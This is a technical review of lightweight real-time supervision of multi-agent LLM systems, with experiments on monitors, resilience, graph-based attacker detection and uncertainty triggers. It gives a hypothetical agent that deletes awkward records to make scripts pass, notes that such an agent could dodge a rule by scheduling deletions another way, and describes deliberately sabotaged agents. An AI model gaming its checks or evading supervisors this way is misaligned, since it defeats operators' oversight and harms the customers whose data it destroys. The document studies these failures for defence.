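# Lightweight Real-Time Supervision in Multi-Agent AI Systems

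## What real-time supervision of agents is

In real-time supervision, a separate component called the supervisor monitors AI systems as they carry out a task and can intervene to keep them on track. It may add a hint, hold back a command or shut out one of the systems. Supervision matters most when several AI systems work together, because one system's mistake can spread to the others. Research on it began in the 1990s, well before the language models that now run most such systems.

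In this field, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, such as searching the web, running a program or sending a message. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share a task, a channel of messages or an environment. Working agents do the task, and a supervisor watches them. Papers also call the supervisor an enforcement agent, an inspector or a guardian.

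*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) describes how the working agents depend on one another. Each agent has some private knowledge *K*, and all of them read a shared channel *C* that holds the messages sent so far. Given a task *T*, an agent picks its next action with probability *P*(action | *K*, *C*, *T*). A false message in *C* changes the probability of every later action by every agent that reads it, and those agents often have no other way to check it. Errors can also enter through tools and stored memories, according to *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A tool can return outdated facts, and an error that one agent saves to memory can mislead the agents that consult it later.

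Suppose a retailer wants duplicate customer records removed from its database and gives the job to four agents. A planner divides the work. A researcher finds out how the database is laid out, a coder uses those findings to write a script, and an executor runs the script on the live database. One supervisor watches all four.

The researcher finds an old help page and reports that records with an empty "region" field are test entries. They actually belong to customers who signed up before the company had regions. The coder reads the report and adds a line that deletes those records. The coder's change is reasonable given the report, and the script is valid, but when the executor runs it, it will delete the records of several thousand real customers.

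### One step through the loop

When the coder sends its script to the executor, the supervisor first has to observe the step, which means receiving the script with enough context to understand it. SupervisorAgent, the system Lin and colleagues built, receives the overall task, the agent's own subtask, a summary of the latest step and the agent's recent trace (the recorded sequence of its steps, messages and tool results). For problems that involve the whole system, it also receives the trace of all the agents. In the retailer's case, the supervisor needs the wider context because the script looks harmless unless it is compared with the original request.

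The trigger is the condition that makes a supervisor examine or act on a step. Here it could be any delete command aimed at the live database, which a simple text search will find almost instantly. The planner's list of subtasks contains no such command, so it passes unexamined. The researcher's false report also passed unexamined a few steps earlier, because it was a sentence about a database field and did not look dangerous.

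Once the trigger fires, the supervisor judges the step. A language model might compare the script with the request and find that the retailer asked to remove duplicates, and that a record with an empty field is not a duplicate. The trigger and the judgement together make up the monitor, which detects trouble, while a separate part of the supervisor acts on it. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful steps it lets pass, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless steps it flags. Barbi and colleagues use a single threshold to set the trade-off between these errors. Their monitor estimates, at every turn, the probability that the group will still succeed, and the system steps in when the estimate drops below the threshold. A higher threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more runs that were going well.

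The supervisor then intervenes. It could hold the script and send it back to the coder with a note about the empty fields, or it could edit the script itself, call a human or remove the coder from the group.

After that the work has to resume. The coder corrects the script and the executor runs it, but the researcher's false report is still in the channel. Unless the supervisor corrects that too, the planner may rely on it an hour later. How far back the agents can go depends on what they have already done. Barbi and colleagues tested their method in a detective game, where the agents had only exchanged information and could start the whole game again. In a fishing simulation, the agents had already consumed part of a shared stock, so they could only repeat the latest round of discussion. Similarly, if an agent deletes a customer record that has no backup, restarting the work won't restore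 it.

### What "lightweight" and "real-time" mean

A lightweight supervisor uses little computation compared with the work it supervises, and developers can add it without retraining or redesigning the working agents. It usually also examines only some interactions closely. Lin and colleagues put a filter written in ordinary code, with no language model, in front of SupervisorAgent because examining every interaction closely would use more computation than they hoped to save. The model behind a lightweight supervisor need not be small. In some of their runs, SupervisorAgent used the same language model as the agents it supervised, and it saved computation because it was called rarely. Barbi and colleagues instead used a small statistical classifier that takes at most four numbers as input and runs at every turn.

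"Real-time" here means that the supervisor's verdict arrives before the next step takes effect, however fast or slow the supervisor is. A supervisor can spend a minute on the retailer's script if the executor waits for the verdict. If the executor doesn't wait, even a verdict that takes a tenth of a second can come too late.

Training changes the agent before the run, in the hope that it will choose well in situations nobody has listed. In review after the run, someone reads the trace, works out which agent made the decisive error at which step, and improves the next version. This helps the retailer's future customers but comes too late for those whose records are gone. Lin and colleagues classify most earlier work on the robustness of multi-agent systems as this kind of review, and offer SupervisorAgent as a complement that acts during the run.

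Many developers use "supervisor" to mean the agent that assigns tasks to the others. In this report, a supervisor is outside the task and can interrupt it. The retailer's planner is a supervisor only in the first sense. It may well notice a bad result, but it is a working agent that reads the same channel as the others and has its own plan to complete.

### Resilience, behaviour and aims

Resilience is how much of its performance a system keeps or regains when one of its parts fails or misbehaves. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured it by making one agent faulty in each of six multi-agent systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages, then compared the system's scores on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation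 with its scores without the faulty agent. On average, scores fell by 5.5% in systems where a higher-level agent oversaw others, 10.5% in systems where all agents talked freely, and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work on to the next. The retailer's four agents form a chain. The sizes of these losses may not carry over to newer models, which have long since overtaken the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o used in the study. But the explanation Huang and colleagues give does not depend on the model. An agent has a chance of spotting a bad answer when it sees several answers to the same question, and an agent in a chain sees only one.

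Resilience concerns performance, and a system can perform well at something its owners never wanted. Behavioural alignment is a separate property, which means acting within what the people in charge intend, whatever the agent's inner aims. If the retailer's executor crashes and a replacement finishes the job within minutes, the system is resilient, but it is not aligned if that job includes deleting real customers' records.

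The phrase "whatever the agent's inner aims" matters because a supervisor can control what an agent does without changing its aims. Suppose nobody misled the coder, but it picked up in training a habit of deleting awkward records so that its scripts would run without errors. A supervisor that blocks every such deletion secures the behaviour the retailer wants, but the habit remains. The deletions will resume if someone switches the supervisor off, or if the coder finds a way to delete records that the supervisor does not recognise. A long period of good behaviour under supervision is therefore rather weak evidence of what an agent would do alone. This may be acceptable to the retailer, which needs an intact database. But a claim that supervision "aligns" agents, if it means that their aims have changed, needs a different kind of evidence.

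### Where the idea comes from

Engineers used outside checks of this sort before anyone built agents from language models. The Simplex architecture in control engineering keeps a simple, trusted controller ready to take over from a complex one. In a 1996 workshop paper, Hägg proposed "sentinels" for groups of software agents. *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Dellarocas and Klein, 2000) describes these as separate services that monitored the agents and could switch to another method of solving the problem, exclude a faulty agent or report to a human operator. These functions cover most of what modern supervisors do. Dellarocas and Klein saw it as a drawback that developers had to tailor the sentinels to each new application.

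Klein and Dellarocas tried to avoid the tailoring in their own project. *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "coordination doctor", a shared service that checks multi-agent systems for symptoms of common failures. They developed the proposal further in a 1999 conference paper. The argument for putting such a service outside the agents is that no single agent can detect some failures. In a circular wait, for example, several agents each stand idle until another delivers its output. Each agent can detect only that its input is late. Finding the circle requires looking at all the agents together, and the only way to fix it is to change which agents wait for which.

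When a new agent joined, it registered a rough model of its normal behaviour. The service looked up the known ways such behaviour goes wrong and created a sentinel to watch for each, such as late tasks or overspent resources. When a sentinel raised an alarm, the service diagnosed the problem by working down a tree of possible causes and questioning the agents involved. It then filled in a repair plan template. Klein and Dellarocas had by then collected about 100 diagnoses and 300 repair strategies. The agents had to be able to describe their own behaviour and change it on request, so a diagnosis was only as reliable as their answers. Dellarocas and Klein suggested guarding against fraudulent agents by recording each agent's past results and expelling agents that repeatedly failed to deliver.

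They did not test that part. Their experiment dealt with a simpler fault, the sudden death of an agent, in a simulated market where agents put tasks out to bid and the winners could subcontract parts of the work, with up to 15 agents involved in one task. "Survivalist" agents handled failures themselves by putting a task out to bid again if its result did not arrive by the deadline. "Citizen" agents relied on sentinels that regularly checked whether each subcontractor was still alive. With long tasks, one death among survivalists could cause a missed deadline and a fresh start at every level above it, and survivalists in the deepest task chains took six to seven times as long as they would have without failures. Citizens took at most 2.2 times as long.

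A supervisor that reacts quickly can add load where the system has no spare capacity. In one setting, where tasks were short and subcontractors scarce, the sentinels made things slightly worse. Early detection saved little time and sent more tasks back to a market that already had too few bidders.

Kaminka and Tambe had agents watch their teammates instead, an approach they introduced in *What is Wrong With Us?* (1998) and developed in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000). Their agents flew simulated helicopters. In one run, a scout and two attackers were supposed to fly to a set point, where the attackers would land and wait. One attacker's sensor failed, and it flew on with the scout towards the enemy. Human observers usually noticed such failures at once, but the agents involved never did in the cases Kaminka and Tambe collected, and each took the others' silence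 to mean that all was well.

The remedy was for an agent to infer a teammate's plan from its movements and compare that plan with its own. A helicopter on the ground is not following the plan "fly the route", so an agent still flying the route knows that the team has split. It can then infer that the split happened because the other pilot believes they have reached the point. Kaminka and Tambe also proved that a single observer, unsure of what its teammates are doing, has to watch all of them and can avoid all misses or all false alarms, but not both. When the agents watch one another, they can avoid both kinds of error by watching only a few key teammates, at least in teams whose members all share the same joint plans.

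This monitor responds only to disagreement. In one test case, the scout never finds the enemy, all three pilots agree to keep waiting, and the mission stalls without an alarm. The monitor would also raise no alarm for the retailer's four agents, because they all accept the researcher's false report.

Early monitors could check an agent against a description of its expected behaviour. Klein and Dellarocas used a model of normal behaviour that the agent had registered, and Kaminka and Tambe had a library of every plan a pilot might follow. Newer monitors mostly lack such a description, because an agent built on a language model writes free text and can attempt almost anything. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) revives Hägg's term "sentinel" for agents that watch continuously and send alerts to a coordinator, which can quarantine an offender.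 The threats it lists include invented facts, collusion between agents and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Any of these can happen while an agent still answers every "are you alive?" message and delivers its work on time.

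## How many supervisors a system needs, and where

A small drone simulation from 2025 tested how the number of supervisors affected the success of a group of six drones, one of them malicious. The supervisors, called enforcers, worked in the same simulated space, watched the other drones for misbehaviour and could "reform" an offender, which switched it back to good conduct. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times with no enforcer, 30 times with one and 30 times with two, and reported success rates of 0%, 7.4% and 26.7%. They concluded that light supervision could improve both alignment and resilience.

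The reported 7.4% success rate for one enforcer can't be right, because no whole number of successes in 30 runs gives that percentage. The run-by-run results show one success, or 3.3%. For two enforcers they show eight, which matches the reported 26.7%. If two enforcers were no better than none, those eight successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 60 runs of the two conditions. The chance that all eight would fall in the 30 runs with two enforcers is C(30, 8)/C(60, 8), or about 0.0023. Fisher's exact test also counts the equally extreme result in the other direction, which gives *p* ≈ 0.005. So two enforcers very probably helped, although the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 12% to 46%. One success with a single enforcer, against none without one, is no evidence that a single enforcer helps, because a lone success has to fall in one group or the other.

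Reforming the malicious drone often didn't save the mission. With two enforcers, 19 runs included a reformed drone, and 11 of those still failed. The other eight were the only successes with two enforcers, so reform may have been necessary. Alternatively, runs that were going well may have lasted longer, giving the enforcers more time to reform the drone.

Every condition included a malicious drone, so nobody knows how often six honest drones would have succeeded. Two enforcers restored nearly all the lost performance if that rate is 30%, but less than a third of it if the rate is 95%. A claim about resilience needs that baseline. A condition with ordinary drones in place of the enforcers would also help separate the effect of supervision from the effect of changing the group. The claim about alignment is weaker still, because enforcers in this simulation can switch on good conduct in other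 drones, and an agent built on a language model has no such switch.

A second supervisor can help by watching parts of the system that the first doesn't cover, or by rechecking the same steps. Suppose each supervisor misses 20% of harmful steps and flags 5% of harmless ones. If both examine every step, either can stop a step, and their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful steps. The false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. In practice the gain will usually be smaller, because supervisors built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

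### How the arrangement of the agents matters

When agents pass work to one another, what a supervisor can catch depends on where it sits in the flow of messages. Huang and colleagues found that one faulty agent reduced performance far more in a chain of agents than in a hierarchy. They made agents faulty in two ways. The first was to corrupt the agent itself by having a language model read its instructions, list ways of doing the task wrong that the other agents would not notice, and rewrite the instructions accordingly. The second was to corrupt only the agent's messages by having a model replace a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message with wrong ones.

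The average losses of 5.5, 10.5 and 23.7 are points on a scale from 0 to 100, and losses differed widely between models. With rewritten instructions, scores fell by 17.4 points from 55.6 for chains of GPT-3.5 agents, and by 37.1 points from 67.2 for chains of GPT-4o agents. Huang and colleagues attribute the newer model's larger loss to its greater skill at following instructions, including harmful ones.

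*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) argues that tests of chains often include no later agent that can correct a mistake, so they confuse a model's skill at sabotage with the chain's fragility. This makes the result for chains harder to interpret. The paper keeps the chain but adds a quality check and sends its findings to an agent that fixes the code. In the retailer's case, that would mean adding an agent between the coder and the executor to test and repair the script.

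The test also included only two systems for each structure, and they differed a great deal. When Huang and colleagues inserted errors into code written by GPT-3.5 agents, a hierarchy called AgentVerse lost 23.2 points. MetaGPT, a chain of five agents modelled on a software company, also lost 23.2 points. The other hierarchy, MAD, lost only 8.5. In MAD, two agents debate the same question in front of a judge, so the judge can always compare the faulty answer with another. Much of the advantage of hierarchy in this test therefore comes from one system, and having a second answer may matter more than having an agent in charge. The other three tasks included only one chain and one flat group (in which all the agents talk freely), because the other chain and flat group could only write code.

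In both hierarchies, the faulty agent was a subordinate (a debater in MAD, the solution-writer in AgentVerse), not the agent that delivers the final result. The 5.5-point loss therefore measures how well an honest overseer copes with a bad subordinate. Huang and colleagues tested more senior agents separately. In MetaGPT, the coding score fell to 22.0 with a faulty product manager, compared with 26.8 with a faulty engineer. In AgentVerse, they made a second agent faulty alongside the solution-writer and gave the group 50 trick arithmetic questions. With rewritten instructions, accuracy was 16% when only the solution-writer was faulty, 14% when the critic was faulty too, and 2% (one correct answer) when the planner was faulty instead of the critic.

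These tests are small, and when Huang and colleagues inserted errors into messages instead, errors in the planner's and the critic's messages did almost equal damage. But it makes sense that a faulty planner would do more damage. If the retailer's planner told everyone to "delete all incomplete records", three competent agents would follow their instructions correctly and still do the wrong job. A supervisor that compares each agent's output only with the subtask the planner assigned would approve every step.

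### An inspector for every message

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors before passing it on. The "Challenger" is an instruction to each working agent to question what the others send, so it needs no extra agent.

The table gives coding scores for Self-collaboration, a chain with an analyst, a coder and a tester.

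| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors introduced | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder's instructions rewritten | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted in coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The headline result, a recovery of 96.4% of the lost performance, comes from the middle row, with both remedies in place. The faulty coder lowered the group's score by 32.9 points, and the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of them. The Inspector alone recovered 31.1. The test has 164 programming problems, so the difference between using the Inspector alone and using both remedies is one problem.

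The Inspector did better against a coder with rewritten instructions, and the Challenger did better against inserted errors, each by six or seven problems. Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion about which remedy suits which fault, and the results don't support one. They do show that checking by the working agents themselves can recover most of the loss, at least when those agents are honest and can run or read the code. The Inspector also did no visible damage when there was nothing to fix, so its corrections to good code can't have been very harmful on balance.

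The Inspector checks every message with a language model, which is the computation that a lightweight supervisor tries to avoid, so this result should not count as a success for lightweight supervision. A check that needs less computation can work as well when the error has a recognisable form. Self-collaboration runs its code through a compiler, and its score only fell from 76.2 to 75.6 when Huang and colleagues inserted syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language. It fell to 40.9 when they inserted errors in what the code does. The retailer's delete command was an error of this second kind, so a syntax check would not have caught it.

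Agents that check one another are especially prone to trusting reassuring text. Huang and colleagues found that a code comment saying the bug had been fixed could lead all six systems to accept code that was still wrong. Planting an obvious error sometimes helped, because it prompted another agent to ask for a correction, and the coder then fixed both the planted error and an existing one. How well agents check each other seems to depend a good deal on whether something prompts them to look closely.

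### Newer tests disagree about hierarchy

Huang and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from 2024. With rewritten instructions, hierarchies lost 9.2 points, flat groups lost 37.8 and chains lost 61.9. With inserted errors, hierarchies again lost the least, but flat groups lost more than chains. Llama 3.1 is also now well behind the models that run agents.

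*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports almost the opposite order. It compares the three structures on three models, keeping the task, fault and model the same while changing the structure. After a message fault, flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks, chains 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

The two studies use the same names for different arrangements, so their results are easier to reconcile than they look. The flat groups in *When Messages Go Wrong* have an extra branch that carries evidence directly to later agents. If a fault destroys the evidence on one path, those agents can still get it from the other. The chains and hierarchies have only one path. Most of the flat groups' advantage disappears when the fault strikes before the extra branch has received the evidence. MAD's judge benefits similarly from receiving two answers to one question. In both studies, the groups that held up best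 gave at least one agent a second source of information.

For the retailer, this suggests a repair that needs no supervisor. If the coder could read both the database's documentation and the researcher's report, it might see that an empty "region" field does not mark a test entry. But extra paths do little to reduce silent failures, which nothing in the system detects. *When Messages Go Wrong* reports a matched set of runs in which 32.1% of flat groups failed, against about 95% of chains and hierarchies. Silent failures made up 51.6% of the failures in flat groups and about 18% of those in the other structures, which is close to 17% of all runs under every structure. The extra paths prevented failures that would have been noticed anyway, so a supervisor would have to catch the silent ones to be worth adding.

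*ResMAS* (2026) finds that resilience to random agent failures increases with the number of agents and of communication links between them. However, more links can make an attack worse, because a malicious or misled agent can then mislead more of the others. *ResMAS* also finds that the agents' instructions strongly affect resilience, which is another reason to be wary of conclusions drawn from structure alone.

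### Central, layered and peer supervision

The retailer could put one supervisor over all four agents, place small checks beside each agent with a central supervisor above them, or ask the agents to check one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes the basic trade-off between local and global observers. A local observer may know its neighbours' behaviour in detail but miss anything that spans several agents. A global observer covers more of the system, often through coarser records, and everyone has to trust it with more information.

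A central supervisor is best placed to compare the coder's script with the retailer's original request, but it can't see the error if it receives only a one-line summary saying "script removes duplicates and test entries". The researcher's report is also a weak point, because a supervisor that only reads messages can't tell whether a statement about the database is true. It would have to query the database itself.

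A supervisor's work grows with the number of links between agents. Four agents in a chain have three handoffs, and ten have nine. In a flat group, where every agent can write to every other, four agents have 12 one-way channels and ten have 90. A central supervisor that can read everything in a chain may have to rely on samples or summaries in a larger flat group.

Under peer supervision, the coder questions the researcher's claim and the executor questions the coder's script. The coder already works with the database, so it could check the claim by looking at a few of the supposed test entries, where it would find names, addresses and perhaps recent orders. But each agent sees only its own part. The executor may confirm that the script does what the coder intended without learning what the retailer asked for. Kaminka and Tambe's proof in favour of mutual watching doesn't apply here, because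 the retailer's agents have no joint plan that all of them know.

Voting doesn't solve this. By the classical result on agreement among unreliable computers, a group of *n* can tolerate *f* faulty members only if *f* < *n*/3, so four agents could tolerate one. That guarantee assumes that the honest members follow the protocol, and it covers whether they agree, not whether they are right. Here the planner, the coder and the executor are all honest, but they would all vote for the researcher's claim because they have no other information about the field. Yang and colleagues make the general point that agreement based on a shared source can overstate the evidence, even without collusion.

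In a layered arrangement, a small check beside the executor might hold any command that would delete more than a hundred records. The central supervisor would then examine the held command alongside the full request. This saves effort, but a harmful step is stopped only if both flag it. With the same error rates as before, the local check misses 20% of harmful steps, and the central supervisor misses 20% of the remaining 80%. Together they miss 36%, compared with 4% when both examine everything and either can intervene. However, the layered arrangement lowers the false alarm rate from nearly 10% to 0.25%.

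So it matters a great deal whether a second layer makes its own checks or only reviews what the layer below sends up. A layered system can do both. The central supervisor could review every held command and also read a random sample of ordinary messages, which might turn up the researcher's report before anyone acts on it. Some harms arise only from the combined actions of several agents, and no local check will send those to the central supervisor.

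### When the supervisor itself fails

Someone has to decide in advance what the executor does if the retailer's only supervisor crashes. The executor can wait for a verdict, which lets one broken component stop the whole job, or it can carry on without supervision. Waiting is clearly the better choice for a database of real customers. A group of agents that answers thousands of routine enquiries an hour might reasonably let the harmless ones through and hold only payments and deletions.

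A supervisor that keeps running but gives bad verdicts is more dangerous than one that stops, because the agents may act on those verdicts. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the Inspector intercepts and rewrites messages between agents. Their method for inserting errors also intercepts and rewrites messages, and in Self-collaboration it cut the coding score by 35.3 points while altering only one agent's output. An attacker who took over the Inspector could rewrite every agent's messages.

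Central control can therefore improve visibility but also increase the damage when control fails, as Yang and colleagues observe. Their review has a separate threat category for attackers who control shared infrastructure, such as a coordinator, a message router or the defences themselves. They find little direct evidence about such attacks, but a large literature on how bad messages spread. Most experiments with supervisors, including those with the drones and the Inspector, assume that the supervisor works as intended.

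With peer supervision, no single component's failure removes all checking, but this is less of an advantage when agents work in a chain. If only the executor reads the coder's script before it runs, and the executor stops checking, the script goes unchecked no matter how careful the planner and the researcher are. Layered supervision helps more, provided that the local check can hold a command without the central supervisor's permission. If the retailer's central supervisor failed, the local check would still stop large deletions, but it would have no way to identify the legitimate ones.

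A second central supervisor on standby protects the system if the first one crashes, but it offers much less protection against a false message that the first one accepted, particularly if both run the same model with the same instructions.

### Finding a bad agent from the pattern of messages

Some supervisors track which agents send messages to which, as well as what each agent writes. They treat the group as a graph, with each agent as a node and each channel from one agent to another as an edge. The graph shows where a bad message can travel.

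*G-Safeguard* (2025) uses a graph neural network, which builds a description of each node, here an agent, by repeatedly combining it with information from neighbouring nodes. The detector uses that description to estimate the probability *p* that the agent is an attacker. It is trained on labelled examples, with *y* = 1 for an attacker and *y* = 0 for an honest agent, to reduce the penalty −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is large when the detector is confident and wrong. In use, it examines the graph after each round of messages and deletes every outgoing edge of the agents it flags. Those agents can still receive messages, but they cannot send any to other agents in the next round.

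A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. *BlindGuard* (2025) learns to recognise anomalies without labelled attacks, and cuts the links to and from any agent it flags. Training this way should help it catch unfamiliar attacks, provided the attacker behaves differently from the other agents. It would probably miss the retailer's researcher, who wrote an ordinary report in good faith.

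Cutting an agent's links also works only if the group can manage without that agent. In a debate among eight agents, the other seven can carry on. In the retailer's chain, the coder would have no description of the database, and the job would stop or, worse, continue on a guess. The cut may also come too late, because *G-Safeguard* changes the graph for the following round and a chain may finish in a single pass, so the script may already have run. Yang and colleagues point to SAIGuard, a newer method that predicts how a message would change the receiving agent and can intercept the message before delivery.

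False alarms do harm by removing useful agents, and even a low error rate adds up because the detector judges every agent many times over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags an honest agent 5% of the time in each round, and its errors are independent, the chance that it cuts off at least one of three honest agents over ten rounds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

*INFA-Guard* (2026) addresses a related problem by distinguishing agents that attack from agents infected by what they read. The coder in the retailer's group is infected. It repeats the researcher's mistake, so a detector that looks only at its output might well flag it, but it would write a correct script if it had correct information. *INFA-Guard* restores infected agents to normal operation instead of treating them as attackers. This suits a chain much better than cutting links, because a chain needs every agent.

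*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) looks for signs of malicious behaviour in activations, the numbers an agent's language model computes internally as it produces text. It compares this approach with *G-Safeguard* and *BlindGuard*. Its measures include the share of attacks that succeed and the share of tasks the group completes. A task counts as completed if the group produces a final output, correct or not. The retailer's group would therefore count as completing its task even if it cut off its researcher and then delivered a script based on guesswork.

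Attack success rates need similar care. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found 13 that calculated their own attack success rate. These 13 used different units and definitions of success. A detector that lets 10% of attacks through in one paper may therefore be worse than one that lets 30% through in another, if the first paper counts single messages and the second counts whole runs in which an attacker had dozens of chances.

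## What makes a supervisor look

The trigger determines which steps a supervisor examines closely. Some triggers need only the text of a command, while others need numbers from inside the agent's language model, and each kind misses problems that another might catch.

### Rules and repetition

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, a pattern that ordinary code compares with each action. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, built Watcher, a supervisor for coding agents. Its technical guide, *Watcher*, describes about 60 built-in rules. Each rule matches a tool's name and the command or file involved, then allows the action, denies it, or refers it to a language model or a human. Checking a rule requires access only to the agent's commands and takes almost no computation.

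Rules fail when the danger depends on context. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives the example of a command that installs a software package. The package may be what the task requires or malicious, and the command can look the same either way. Rules also fail when an agent can get the same effect another way. The retailer's rule catches delete commands, but the coder could mark the records as expired and leave a nightly clean-up job to delete them.

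Rules can also apply to a whole run. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) presents LivePlan, which records an agent's actions as a graph with an edge from each action to the next. An edge that leads back to an earlier action means the agent has repeated itself, and several such loops suggest it is stuck. LivePlan also labels each step with its phase, such as finding the bug or testing the fix, so it can detect an agent that submits a fix without testing it or spends too long in one phase. Like the filter in front of SupervisorAgent, it runs ordinary code and calls a language model for advice only when something looks wrong. It blocks an untested submission but lets a long search continue with a hint, because some bugs take a long time to find.

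Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan on a single coding agent with Python problems from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of faults in real software. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent's model, LivePlan raised the share of problems solved from 21.8% to 34.1%. When the adviser checked the run every five steps rather than on a signal, the share rose only to 28.8%. Checking on a signal also did better with the other two models, by 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points. LivePlan cost more per problem than the scheduled adviser with two of the three models ($0.15 against $0.12 with DeepSeek-V3). Much of the gain depended on help from the adviser, which was a stronger model than the agent. When ready-made messages replaced the adviser, the same triggers brought DeepSeek-V3 only to 25.0%.

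LivePlan cannot detect an agent that makes steady progress towards the wrong result. The retailer's coder could study the database, write the script, test it and submit it in the right order. The tests would pass if the coder based them on the researcher's false report.

### When an agent is unsure

As an agent writes, its language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A model that spreads its probability over several options is less certain than one that puts nearly all of it on one. Barbi and colleagues built their monitor on this signal. It examines the places in an agent's reasoning and chosen action where the agent names a suspect, in the detective game, or a number of fish, in the fishing simulation. At each place it takes the probabilities *p* of the possible tokens and calculates three quantities:

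- Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, is the average surprise, where the surprise of a token is −log *p*.
- Varentropy, *V* = Σ *p* (−log *p* − *H*)², is the variance of the surprise.
- Kurtosis, *K* = Σ *p* (−log *p* − *H*)⁴ / *V*², is large when most of that variance comes from rare and very surprising tokens.

An agent that puts 50% on each of two suspects has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its varentropy is 0 because both options are equally surprising, and its kurtosis is undefined. An agent that puts 80% on one suspect and 5% on each of four others has a similar entropy, 0.78, but a varentropy of 1.23 and a kurtosis of 3.25. Varentropy therefore distinguishes a tie from a clear favourite with several unlikely alternatives much better than entropy alone.

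The monitor's inputs are the highest value of each quantity in a turn and the turn number. To estimate success from these inputs, Barbi and colleagues labelled each turn of 210 training games with the game's final result. They then fitted a ridge regression, which keeps a formula's coefficients small, to powers and products of the inputs. They used another 90 games to choose the inputs, the formula's complexity and the threshold. They credited a monitor for alarms in failed games and penalised it for alarms in successful games and for failed games with no alarm.

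The chosen monitors had little in common. Some used entropy alone and some varentropy alone, and kurtosis appeared in only one of the six monitors for the main version of the detective game. Their thresholds ranged from 0.36 to 0.55. A developer who changes the agent's model should therefore expect to train a new monitor, which requires a record of both successes and failures. Barbi and colleagues had to leave two models out of the fishing simulation because those models almost never succeeded. But a harder version of the same task needed no retraining, as a monitor trained on games with 10 suspects also helped in games with 6 and 14.

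In the main version of the detective game, one agent knows what the culprit looks like and the other knows what all 10 suspects look like. The first asks questions and eventually accuses someone. The second can answer a question or volunteer a list of suspects who share some feature. In the other version, all the agents can see all 20 suspects, but each has different clues about the culprit. At each turn, an agent can share a clue, accuse someone or pass. An accusation ends the game, so one agent's hasty guess can make the whole group lose.

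When the estimated chance of success fell below the threshold, the group restarted with an empty channel. Barbi and colleagues compared this monitor with a random one, which triggered a reset with a fixed probability at each turn. The table shows the percentage of games solved when each monitor could trigger one reset, averaged over three or four runs of the same 180 games.

| Game and model | No reset | Random reset | Monitored reset |
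|---|---|---|---|
| Different roles, GPT-4o | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.3 |
| Different roles, Llama 3.1 70B | 53.6 | 54.7 | 64.3 |
| Different roles, Qwen 2.5 72B | 59.9 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| Equal roles, GPT-4o | 67.2 | 67.4 | 71.3 |
| Equal roles, Llama 3.1 70B | 56.4 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| Equal roles, Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.5 | 64.2 | 66.1 |

Monitored resets gained 7.2 points on average. Random resets, which involved no real monitoring, gained 1.8 points, about a quarter as much. In the game with equal roles, they gained about two fifths as much as monitored resets. Results also varied a good deal between runs. Llama's four monitored runs in the game with different roles ranged from 55.6% to 73.3%.

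If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *s*, restarting games at random doesn't change the average success rate, because it replaces one attempt with another just like it. Now suppose a monitor restarts some games that would have failed and some that would have succeeded, and these make up fractions *a* and *b* of all games. The success rate then changes by *as* − *b*(1 − *s*). At *s* = 0.6, restarting a game that would have failed gains 0.6 of a win on average, and restarting one that would have succeeded loses 0.4. The gain from a second attempt therefore depends on which games the monitor restarts. Random resets may have helped a little because they had more turns in which to occur in long games, which were more often going badly.

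Barbi and colleagues' ablations, which replaced one part of the method at a time, support this account. They used Qwen in the game with different roles, where the full method gained 10.3 points. With the worst candidate classifier, the method gained about 2 points, no better than random resets. When they kept the good classifier but reset only the step of the agent that set off the alarm, the score was 3.2 points lower than with no intervention. The earlier messages, including any false statements, stayed in the channel. They did not test a monitor that used only the turn number, so the classifier may partly be detecting games that have gone on too long rather than uncertainty.

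A second reset raised the average gain from 9.0 to 11.8 points in the game with different roles but added nothing in the other game. The largest gain in the detective games, 17.4 points, came from Llama with two resets and 14 suspects. The monitor needs very little computation, but the resets add a lot because they make games longer. Games took 1.4 to 1.6 times as many turns with one reset and up to 1.9 times as many with two.

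The fishing results are less convincing. In each round, agents took fish from a shared stock and the remainder doubled, up to the stock's original size. The group survived if the stock lasted 12 rounds. With Qwen 1.5 110B, survival rose from 35% without the monitor to 55% with it, the 20-point gain that the paper reports as its largest. But that is a rise from 7 games to 11 out of 20, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.34). Groups of GPT-4o agents survived every game with or without the monitor. They used the stock more efficiently with it, scoring 76.0% instead of 69.1%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

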